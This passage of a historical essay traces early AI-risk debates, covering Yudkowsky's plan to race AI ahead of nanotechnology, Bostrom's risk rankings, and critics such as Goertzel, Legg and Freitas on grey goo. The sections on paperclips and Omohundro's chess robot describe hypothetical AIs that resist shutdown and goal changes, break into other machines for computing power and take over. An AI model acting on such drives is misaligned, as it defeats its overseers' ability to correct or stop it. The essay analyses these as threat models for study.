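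These ranges show why Yudkowsky was in a hurry. If the remaining probability is split evenly between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology has a 97.5% chance of arriving before an AI finished in 2020. That chance falls to 50% for an AI finished in 2012 and 17.5% for one finished in 2007. After his revision, even an AI finished in 2010 had at best an even chance of coming first. He therefore set 2010 as the target and said 2005 would be better.

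He thought AI was ten years behind, but that money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to speed up, so he thought it had basically no chance of winning. More rational adults were only five years behind, but they would still be human, and he saw little chance that a government would hand them power.

Yudkowsky considered 2010 the probable deadline for AI, but "not the most likely date" for it. Elsewhere in the plan he feared that the deadline might be closer to 2005, and described what to do if nanotechnology came first. One idea was to have designs for space stations ready, so that some people could survive a war on Earth. He thought the most effective idea was to design a seed AI in advance for the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible, and switch it on as soon as they existed. He also suggested storing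 knowledge of AI somewhere such as Australia, in case a nuclear war set civilisation back by ten to fifty years.

### Two actions

An appendix to the plan explains how to choose between futures. Yudkowsky's example compares two actions, each with its own chance of nanowar and of a Singularity. The last column gives the remaining probability.

| | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
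| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

He recommended multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding up the results, but he gave no values. If the Singularity is worth 100, "neither" is worth 0 and nanowar is worth −*d*, then Action 1 is worth 50 − 0.3*d* and Action 2 is worth 45 − 0.2*d*. Action 1 is better if *d* is below 50, and Action 2 is better if *d* is above 50. Two people who agree on every probability in the table can therefore choose differently because they disagree about how bad nanowar is.

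The choice also depends on what happens in the world with neither. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons would eventually destroy the world. On that view, the world with neither would probably end in nanowar later, so nanowar now is only a little worse, and *d* is small. For example, if the world with neither has a 30% chance of reaching the Singularity later and otherwise ends in nanowar, *d* is about 43 and Action 1 scores only slightly higher, 37.1 to 36.4. Extreme pessimism about the future can therefore justify accepting a higher risk of disaster now.

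Yudkowsky said he had never done this arithmetic. He thought rough comparisons were enough, and that people should decide some other way if small changes in the numbers could reverse the answer. By that rule, his own example can't decide the question until someone supplies a value for nanowar far from 50.

### From a target to a forecast

The plan's estimated budget was about $100,000 to start work and $300,000 to keep the project running for at least three years. In the plan's first version, outside programmers were to do most of the work. A small group would release a basic AI design that anyone could modify, companies would use it to make software development cheaper, and the resulting industry would produce the parts of a seed AI.

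After the Singularity Institute started in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note calling much of this obsolete. He now believed that a private research team might be able to build the seed AI directly, with fewer resources than he had thought. That October, the institute wrote on its website that it expected its AI to surpass humans sometime between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though it called this a guess that depended heavily on funding.

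The forecast is about ten years earlier than the 2020 Yudkowsky had given for AI at the current rate, and it nearly matches the deadline he had set for beating nanotechnology. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI. He may have believed this, but nobody had built anything that supported the new date, and he had a strong motive to believe he could finish by 2010, because he thought humanity would die if he finished later.

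### What the race argument depends on

The case for building AI as fast as possible has five premises:

1. At the current rate, nanotechnology will arrive before AI.
2. Soon after it arrives, a war or an accident will probably kill most people or everyone, and no defence, deterrent or ban can reliably prevent this.
3. A small group can bring AI forward by ten years or more.
4. A seed AI will quickly become powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe.
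5. It will use that power well, or at least better than people would use nanotechnology.

The claim that a small group could speed up AI so much had the least support. Yudkowsky's main evidence was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb and had produced promising results in games and chip design. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the only real attempt anyone had made to design a whole mind. This encouraged him, because it meant that AI did not have a long record of failed attempts. A sceptic could argue from the same lack of attempts that nobody knew how long the work would take.

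But the argument depends mostly on the second premise, that disaster is nearly certain once nanotechnology exists. Yudkowsky's 30% chance of survival already included the chance that AI would arrive in time, so he must have thought the chance without AI was even lower. Anyone who believes this should prefer even a dangerous AI to none. If humanity has, say, a 20% chance of surviving without AI, an AI with a 40% chance of turning out well doubles its chance of survival, despite a 60% chance of disaster. This is why he told the list that he wasn't "being picky" about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

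So Yudkowsky had no need to show that AI was safe, and he spent little effort on it. When another subscriber, Billy Brown, asked what would happen to the project if Yudkowsky died halfway through, he replied that keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing anything stupid, and that he had already written down most of the major precautions. In March 1999 he claimed only that AIs might be no more hostile than superhuman humans. By October 2000 the institute was more confident, and its website said that AIs built to its design would be friendly. Yudkowsky later disavowed this view.

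His dates also turned out wrong. By 2015, nobody had built a general-purpose assembler or used one in a war. The researcher Ben Garfinkel later cited the forecasts as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky about AI.

### Replies on the mailing list

Brown objected to the second premise, pointing out that people at the Foresight Institute had thought hard about how to prevent grey goo. Yudkowsky answered that their proposed defence, a network of protective machines known as an active shield, might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military ones. He argued that, compared with nuclear weapons, nanotechnology would be more destructive, easier to develop unnoticed, better suited to a first strike and more rewarding to use. Threatened nuclear powers might attack before a rival had it.

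Brown also doubted that a nuclear war would end civilisation. He thought it would set industry back to roughly its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, but that people would still reach a Singularity afterwards. Yudkowsky accepted this as reassuring, but asked whether humanity's odds would be any better the second time. He guessed that the industries needed for nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet, and so faster than the conditions for AI. Neither man had data to support his guess.

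The most persistent critic was the subscriber who posted as den Otter. He agreed that nanotechnology was dangerous, but thought Yudkowsky exaggerated its threat and underestimated the threat from "Powers", their word for superhuman minds. Nanoweapons, he wrote, were fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people. A Power would be completely unpredictable, and everyone else would be at its mercy. He wanted to leave Earth when the trouble started, perhaps for a colony on Mars that could support itself for ten years or more, and continue work on uploading there. He told Brown that the colonists could wait to leave until nanotechnology was nearly practical.

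The two men also wanted different things. For den Otter, a good Singularity was one in which he became superhuman, and he would have done almost anything to delay it until he could. Yudkowsky cared whether humanity survived. He thought that turning a person into the first Power would take extremely advanced nanotechnology and could not realistically happen before 2040, and that someone would be able to destroy the world long before then. He wrote that "We're all in this together," rejecting the idea that some people could save themselves at the expense of the rest.

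In July 1999 den Otter called the AI plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to stop the Singularity. Each was right about the weakness in the other's plan. Mars would offer little protection from a dangerous AI, as den Otter admitted in a message that Yudkowsky quotes in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), and delaying a safe one would leave the people on Earth exposed to nanotechnology for longer.

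Another subscriber, Dan Fabulich, pointed out that nothing prevented them from pursuing both space travel and AI. Yudkowsky said he had already proposed doing both, but he worried about den Otter's wish to outlaw AI, which he feared would delay it until after a nanotechnological catastrophe. Fabulich doubted that a ban was even possible, since Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a good debugging tool, which no government was likely to outlaw. Den Otter denied calling for a ban. He wanted AI "curbed", and not necessarily by the state.

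Lyle Burkhead (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, told both sides of the debate on the list that they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. He quoted a milder complaint from a subscriber named Anders, almost certainly Anders Sandberg, who later worked at FHI. Anders thought discussions of Powers suffered because people didn't check their ideas against reality. He noted that new technology costs money, and that when one group has it, others usually have it too or are close behind. This is a serious objection to any scenario in which one laboratory or one AI determines the outcome within hours. Burkhead mostly offered ridicule, but he was right to distrust dates that came from interpolating guesses.

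### Joy's call to give the technologies up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought similar fears to a much larger audience in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought these technologies would require mainly knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause destruction on a huge scale. He took the idea of grey goo from Drexler. He also thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

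Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous technologies and limit the search for some kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment. His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He wanted international verification, and suggested that scientists and engineers adopt a code of conduct similar to the Hippocratic oath.

Joy and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such restraint could work. *The Plan to Singularity* says to assume that in any large group at least one person will take the action you are worried about. If a single replicator can destroy the biosphere, a ban that almost everyone obeys will fail. Joy's precedent is weak evidence against this, because it involved a government giving up its own weapons. The Soviet Union also secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such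 weapons.

However, Yudkowsky's rule also counts against his own plan. If someone will always misuse nanotechnology, someone will also build an AI carelessly. He therefore had to assume that the first superhuman AI would be both well-behaved and powerful enough to stop all later ones. Joy did not assume this and saw intelligent machines as one of the dangers, so he had no reason to hurry towards them.

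### Bostrom's list and the order of arrival

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), published in an academic journal, also made the case for getting AI first. He had presented an earlier version at a Foresight gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Joy and Gubrud for their help.

Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might go extinct in a sudden disaster, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, an engineered disease fifth, and accidental "grey goo", in which self-replicating nanomachines spread out of control, sixth. He thought responsible engineers could prevent such accidents, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature. Malicious use was harder to prevent,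 because a destructive replicator looked much easier to build than a defence against it, and needed no rare isotopes or large factories.

He described the ranking as a starting point for discussion. It understates his concern about AI, because flawed superintelligence also ranks second on a separate list of futures in which some advanced civilisation survives but realises only a tiny part of what was possible. An AI could cause such a future by pursuing the wrong goals without killing everyone. A takeover by a single upload that makes itself superhuman ranks first on that list.

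Bostrom gave his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all existential risks, not just AI, and has no end date, so it can't be compared directly with Yudkowsky's 30% chance of survival.

Like Yudkowsky, he doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a technology with large commercial value. He argued instead for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies down and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought superintelligence was worth speeding up because it could advise governments and would accelerate progress in nanotechnology enough to shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and adequate defences. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence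 safer. The main exception was that it would make uploading much easier, which would help if uploads were a safer route to superintelligence than AI.

The argument is stronger than it may appear. Suppose humanity will eventually build both technologies. Let *a* be the probability that superintelligence causes an existential disaster, *n* the probability that nanotechnology does if it comes first, and *m* the lower probability that nanotechnology does if a superintelligence is already there to help. If the risks are otherwise independent, the chances of surviving both are:

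- superintelligence first: (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*)
- nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*)

Both products contain 1 − *a*, so the comparison depends only on *m* and *n*. Unless superintelligence is certain to be fatal, it should come first whenever it makes nanotechnology safer, however dangerous it is itself. With *a* at 20%, *n* at 30% and *m* at 5%, the chance of survival is 76% if superintelligence comes first and 56% if nanotechnology does. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on Yudkowsky's dates or his near certainty of nanowar.

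His argument relied on *a* being the same in both cases. He wrote, correctly, that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", but they might be better prepared if they had longer to work out how to give a machine the right goals. If hurrying raises *a* from 20% to 50%, the chance of survival with superintelligence first falls from 76% to 47.5%, and letting nanotechnology come first becomes the better choice. In this example, the two orders are equally good when *a* rises to about 41%.

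## How AI became the main threat (2000–2008)

In arguing for building superintelligence before nanotechnology, Bostrom assumed that hurrying wouldn't make the machine more dangerous. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought so too, because he believed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. The programmers' choice of goals therefore hardly mattered compared with speed. He gave up this belief between 2000 and 2002, and came to see AI itself as the most likely cause of human extinction.

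### Why a superintelligence was supposed to be good

Bostrom never shared the belief. In an exchange on the Extropian list in December 1998, he pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked. He was willing to accept that a superintelligence would recognise good and bad, but he thought its motives would determine whether it acted on that knowledge. He therefore argued that its builders should give it strong moral drives and make it value human survival.

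Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". If programmers told the machine to preserve humans but defined "human" too rigidly, people might live for billions of years, forbidden to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. He thought errors in hand-written values would either cancel out or build up, and in the second case nobody could predict the result. He wanted the machine to look for the correct answers instead. He even thought it would be immoral to make sure that the machine was kind to humans, since that might not be right.

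He also had an argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do whatever morality turned out to be. He reconstructed it ten years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of autobiographical posts. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, say zero. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *V* the value of an action if it does. The expected value of the action is

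*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0

If life has no meaning, every action has the same value, so that possibility can't affect the choice, and people may as well act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have tried and failed for 2,500 years to find out what that meaning is, so humanity needs a superintelligence to do it. If the superintelligence then wipes out humanity, either that was right or nothing is right or wrong, and building it wasn't wrong in either case.

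The algebra is correct, but the argument mistakenly assumes that "right" refers to something that would compel any mind to act. Yudkowsky later considered this his basic mistake. The argument also assumes that nothing is at stake if nothing compels every possible mind, and most people who want to stay alive would disagree.

### Friendly AI as a fallback

That last problem started the change. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to Yudkowsky in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who funded the Singularity Institute, was probably one of them. They would have reason to oppose Yudkowsky's project and support one that respected their wishes. Yudkowsky didn't want to mislead Atkins or fight over the Singularity, so he began to work out a backup morality for the AI in case pure logic gave it none.

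*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky's book-length design for a benevolent AI, described the features such an AI would need and how its psychology was likely to differ from a human's. One of his main proposals was that the AI should treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what those goals ought to be. The AI would then have no reason to resist if they corrected a mistake, because it would regard the correction as better information about its goals. This partly answered the problem he had raised against Bostrom in 1998.

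In 2001 Yudkowsky still hadn't rejected his earlier view. He recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that he had thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. Before that, he had wanted any superintelligence, by any method that might work, and preferably by all of them at once. By 2001 he had dropped his idea of a huge open-source project, but the Singularity Institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had enough money. In 2008 he thought that having a fallback had made it too easy to give up his old view gradually. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, and patch his strategy each time instead of starting again.

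### The break in 2002

He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science fiction story he never finished helped to finally change his mind. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs things without thinking. For the story, he invented a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome without a mind or evolution. He then saw that all three steer the future into a small set of the possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

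Yudkowsky came to think of an AI as a physical process that makes particular things happen, rather than as a clever mind that might grow wise enough to choose better goals. In this view, an AI has a model that predicts the results of its actions and a utility function that ranks those results. The same machine with a different utility function would pursue different results. Improving the model makes the machine better at getting what it ranks highly, but doesn't bring the ranking closer to what people call right.

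He then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. Presumably a machine that has to be ready for whatever purpose it discovers would keep preparing if it never discovered one.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this realisation to late 2002. He had accepted years earlier that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but still assumed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would happen and be too smart to go wrong. He had also judged his plan against his rivals' plans, and now saw that even the best available project could be fatal. He decided to stop planning to write code until he knew it was safe.

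Yudkowsky wrote this account about six years later, and admitted that he wasn't sure of the order or even the year of the events. People who were there had already corrected him once. The account therefore rests on his memory, but an earlier message, which he sent to the SL4 list on 29 December 2004, confirms that he changed his mind. In it he said he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He partly blamed his parents and others who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and said that arguing against it had set him up to make the opposite mistake about machines.

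In the same message he said a Friendly AI would be harder to build than one that merely improves itself, because its builders would have to understand why every algorithm worked and couldn't just combine promising methods and see what happened. When another subscriber wondered what AI was likely to do, he answered that it would turn the solar system into paperclips. In 1999 he had wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, but by 2004 he wanted a Friendly AI to arrive before somebody else's unfriendly one.

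On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he doesn't share. Taken literally, this includes *Creating Friendly AI*. It also overstates how much he had changed. He still thought a self-improving AI could become enormously powerful very fast, and hoped that such a machine would save the world.

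He changed his mind because he found a flaw in his own reasoning, not because of a new AI system or a failed experiment. Whether he was right to do so therefore depends on his new arguments.

### Paperclips

The best-known example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He thought someone could build a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. It would do this without being stupid or broken, and it might understand human morality better than any philosopher does and use that understanding only to predict what people would do to stop it.

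Bostrom feared that a well-meaning team would make a serious mistake when designing an AI's goals. He also worried about a subtler failure, in which the AI created a world that looked good to the people who asked for it but had permanently lost something essential to human life.

The example shows only that high intelligence and a worthless goal can go together, not how often they would. Some philosophers would reject even that, because they think a mind clever enough to discover moral truths would be motivated to act on them. Bostrom's 1998 reply, that knowing what is good is different from wanting to do it, still applies. The example's point is modest enough for some opponents to accept. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

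### A chess robot that doesn't want to be switched off

A machine with an odd goal might still leave people alone. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, explained why it probably wouldn't in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot with the apparently harmless goal of winning at chess. If it can make plans about the world beyond the board, it has several reasons to cause trouble:

- It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off.
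- More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to get more, including by breaking into other machines.
- If someone gave it a different goal, it would win fewer games in future, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.

A machine that makes paperclips or proves theorems has reason to seek power and protect itself, even if nobody programs it to, because power and survival are useful for nearly every goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers deliberately counteract them.

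Real chess programs have never behaved like this, because they consider only moves on a board. Omohundro's argument is about machines that pursue a goal consistently and can choose among a very wide range of actions. No such machines existed in 2008. What a machine has reason to do also depends on whether people can stop it. A robot that people can easily overpower may do best by cooperating with them. The argument is much more alarming if, as Yudkowsky thought possible, one machine can become far more powerful than everyone else before they notice.

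### Why a nearly right goal may not be enough

Programmers could try to avoid all this by giving the machine a goal that people would be happy for it to pursue without limit. Yudkowsky argued that this is much harder than it sounds. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about any outcome its user can specify. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and the device fulfills the request by making the gas main explode, which throws her body clear.

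The user can require that she be alive, but she might survive with terrible injuries, and he would need another condition to rule those out. Yudkowsky also considered adding an emergency button for users to press if they regret their wish, and setting the device to avoid any future in which someone presses it. The device could meet that condition by having a burning beam fall on the user before he can reach the button.

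A human rescuer wouldn't need these instructions, because they would already care about most of the things the man forgot to mention. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would lack these concerns unless someone had managed to program all of them in.

Machines that learn from examples may have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, retells a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks. It worked on their photographs but failed everywhere else, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, though this type of failure is common enough.

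Yudkowsky was criticising a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence trained on pictures of smiles might meet its goal just as well by filling a galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard answered that the comparison with the tanks doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, because a system that acts, receives rewards and adjusts can keep learning from its mistakes. This is a fair reply as long as people can still correct the system. If Omohundro was right, a system with a slightly wrong goal would try to prevent the correction once it was powerful enough.

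Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Bostrom in 1998, using the example of people forced to live for billions of years. At the time, he saw it as a reason not to give the machine any values. After he stopped believing that the machine would find the right values by itself, he saw it as a reason to work out exactly which values to give it before switching it on.

### AI still had to come before nanotechnology

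Although Yudkowsky considered AI very dangerous, he wrote in the 2008 chapter that he would "greatly prefer" it to arrive before nanotechnology, other things being equal, provided that the AI was Friendly. His reason was essentially the one Bostrom had given in 2002, that AI would help people survive nanotechnology but not the other way round. Bostrom had repeated the argument in the paper that introduced the paperclip example, and concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care.

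The proviso about friendliness changed the practical conclusions. In 1999 Yudkowsky suggested designing a seed AI in advance for the enormous computers that nanotechnology would provide. By 2008 he considered such computers dangerous, because they would reduce the skill needed to build an AI without making it easier to build a safe one. He had the same worry about faster computers in general, and joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

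He had also become more interested in making people smarter, because more intelligent people should be better at making AI safe. He had dismissed the idea in 1999 as too slow. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quotes beneath *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he offered his ideas on the subject to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend. Nobody had that much money for it, so he stayed with AI.

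### From writing code to working out what to write

The Singularity Institute changed more slowly than Yudkowsky did. In 2008 it helped pay for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had the title of Director of Research, although by his own account OpenCog was the only institute research he directed. The connection weakened after a change of leadership, and by 2010 the institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work.

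Yudkowsky hadn't given up on building a superintelligence, but he wanted to understand the problem first. He complained that AGI researchers gave no credit to anyone who admitted they weren't ready to write code. Goertzel pointed out in the comments that this work was already called theoretical AI research and that many academics did it. By 2013, theoretical research was the institute's whole strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be dealing with AI friendliness, so the institute would have to. It would bring together people who could identify the theoretical problems, and find the money to pay them.

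When Yudkowsky described this strategy in 2008, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, immediately objected. He thought people who worked on safety without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also expected that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race.

Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be added later as a separate module. He saw work on Friendly AI as work on AGI that excluded most possible designs because they were unstable. Legg answered that this made the group's position worse, since a small group would be attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods than everyone else. He argued that its work probably wouldn't affect the future if it was unlikely to finish first.

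Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. He and Legg were both right about something, as a little algebra shows. Let *p* be the chance that the careful group finishes first, *s* the chance that its AI turns out well, and *r* the chance that a rival's AI does. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*r* + *p* × (*s* − *r*)

Nesov argues that winning is useful only if the group's AI is more likely to turn out well than its rival's. Legg argues that if the group has almost no chance of winning, it hardly matters how safe its AI would be. Suppose a rival's AI has a 10% chance of turning out well. A very careful group has a 5% chance of winning and a 90% chance of success if it does, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 14%. If it cuts corners, it might have a 30% chance of winning and a 30% chance of success, which raises the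 overall chance to 16%. On these invented numbers, the group should hurry, but not if hurrying would bring its own chance of success below about 23%.

Yudkowsky thought hurrying would bring that chance close to zero, because other AGI researchers were ignoring basic problems that he considered certain to be fatal. Carl Shulman, also in the comments, gave what is probably the most useful answer to Legg. He said that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival isn't always a mistake, but that people tend to apply this reasoning in a biased way, because every team finds it easy to believe that its rivals are the reckless ones. Yudkowsky himself had been an example in 1999, when he was willing to accept almost any AI if it arrived before nanotechnology.

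The objection also depends on the assumption that the careful group must build the AI itself. A reader who later joined the discussion suggested that if one group worked out how to make AI safe and another how to build it, they might be able to combine their results.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

By 2010 people influenced by the institute were telling Goertzel that his project might kill everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a design that was "provably" safe was highly likely to do so. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from four premises:

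1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that isn't provably friendly would probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

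Goertzel found the first premise plausible but wasn't convinced, since great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He thought human values were fairly robust, given how much they had already changed. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent human, and he expected gradual progress until then. He didn't think anybody knew enough to say what would follow a takeoff.

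He also doubted that a proof of safety was possible. Physicists revise their theories, so a proof about a real machine could fail if the physics it relied on turned out to be wrong. Nobody knew how to turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal, either. He preferred to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, and study how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue or stop, with much better knowledge than they had in 2010.

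Goertzel was right that the published arguments didn't show that disaster was "highly likely". If there were a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 60% chance that it would end in disaster when the builders were careful but had no proof of safety, the risk would be 30%. That is less than "highly likely", but it would easily justify the institute's existence, which he didn't dispute. His objection to the first premise matters less than it seems, because programmers don't pick minds at random, and the institute's case depended more on how badly a near miss would turn out.

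Yudkowsky had already objected to the plan of learning from early systems in his 2004 message to the SL4 list. He called slow improvement by human programmers "a nice fantasy" in which people always have time to see threats coming. He thought there might be no such time once an AI could improve itself. Goertzel's plan depends on there being years, rather than days, between an artificial toddler and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length in 2008 how long that transition would take, but did not agree.

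Goertzel said that only a rather small part of the futurist community accepted the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil among the well-informed people who, like him, didn't. His own fears were mostly about "nasty people" misusing early AGIs. He suspected that unaided humans couldn't handle all the dangerous technologies they were creating, such as nanotechnology, and that an advanced AGI was their best hope of surviving the century. Yudkowsky had believed much the same in 1999.

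## Why fear of nanotechnology faded

In 2008 nanotechnology was still close to the top of the community's list of dangers, but by 2020 it had almost disappeared. Four plausible reasons are that runaway replicators came to look less likely, chemists doubted that assemblers could work, no assembler had been built by the forecast dates, and the community came to worry about AI instead. The evidence about who stopped worrying, and when, fits some of these explanations much better than others.

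### How fast grey goo could spread

Shortly after Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a researcher at Zyvex, made the first detailed estimate of how quickly tiny machines could turn all living matter into copies of themselves. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), concentrated on living things because they contain plenty of both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either.

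His first results were alarming. The smallest workable replicator might have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds, and in theory its descendants could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours. Replicators released at a single point would take weeks to spread around the world on the wind, but an attacker could cut that to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites.

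What slows them down is heat. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, Drexler's estimate for designs that don't try to save energy. The biosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so converting all of it releases

10⁸ J/kg × 5 × 10¹⁵ kg = 5 × 10²³ J

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. At 4°C above its normal temperature, it gives off roughly 10¹⁶ watts more. At that rate, losing the heat takes about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas gives as about 20 months. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter, and people would notice them sooner. He concluded that defenders would have enough warning in every scenario he examined, as long as someone was watching for the replicators.

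One of his own scenarios puts this in doubt. He imagined airborne machines made from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air and powered by sunlight. They would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, which leaves about three and a half hours to respond. He proposed a defensive fleet of machines that would pull fine nets through the atmosphere, but one sweep would take about 24 hours. He expected the fleet to catch up anyway, because the replicators would multiply much more slowly once they shaded each other, but somebody would have to build the fleet in advance.

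Hal Finney posted a critique, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000), to the Extropian list on 13 May. He pointed out that the 20-month figure applies only if the replicators are meant to stay hidden until they have eaten everything, and that people would notice the loss of New York without checking the global temperature. He also thought the machines could waste far less heat than Freitas assumed. Plants already waste less, and Drexler thought a thousandth of Freitas's figure was possible in theory. The warning time shrinks in proportion to the waste heat. In another of Freitas's scenarios, where the Earth gets hotter, the last stage takes seven months, but it would take only about three weeks if the machines wasted a tenth as much heat.

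Finney also found Freitas's contest between attackers and defenders lopsided. The defenders included 10²¹ machines that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, while the attackers were less efficient than grass. Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, replied that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots, and that governments could launch infrared telescopes and point them at the Earth. Bradbury answered the question of detection well, but Finney mainly doubted whether anyone could stop the machines after detecting them.

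Yudkowsky sided with Finney, although he didn't think the question mattered much. He expected the first military uses of nanotechnology to be better fighter jets, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons. Humanity would have to survive both, he thought, before anyone could release replicators into the biosphere. He wrote that even if Freitas was right about everything, there might still be no safe path to nanotechnology. He also doubted that calculations of this kind could predict the outcome of an arms race, since people couldn't reliably protect their own computers even though they control every byte.

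In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small advocacy group, argued that manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. Drexler had already described the alternative, a desktop factory with conveyors and fixed positioning devices. Its products could include another desktop factory, but it could not escape and consume a forest.

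However, factories that make factories can still double in number very quickly. Gubrud's 1997 argument about arms races depends only on this, so it was as strong as before. In *Grey Goo in Perspective*, Treder (2004) announced the paper to the Extropian list and warned that fear of runaway machines was diverting attention from more serious risks of molecular manufacturing. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) named strategic competition as one of the neglected issues. The people who did most to discredit grey goo were therefore still worried about other risks from nanotechnology.

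### Whether assemblers could work

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a form of carbon, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that they would be too fat to fit into the space available. He also thought the fingers would be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

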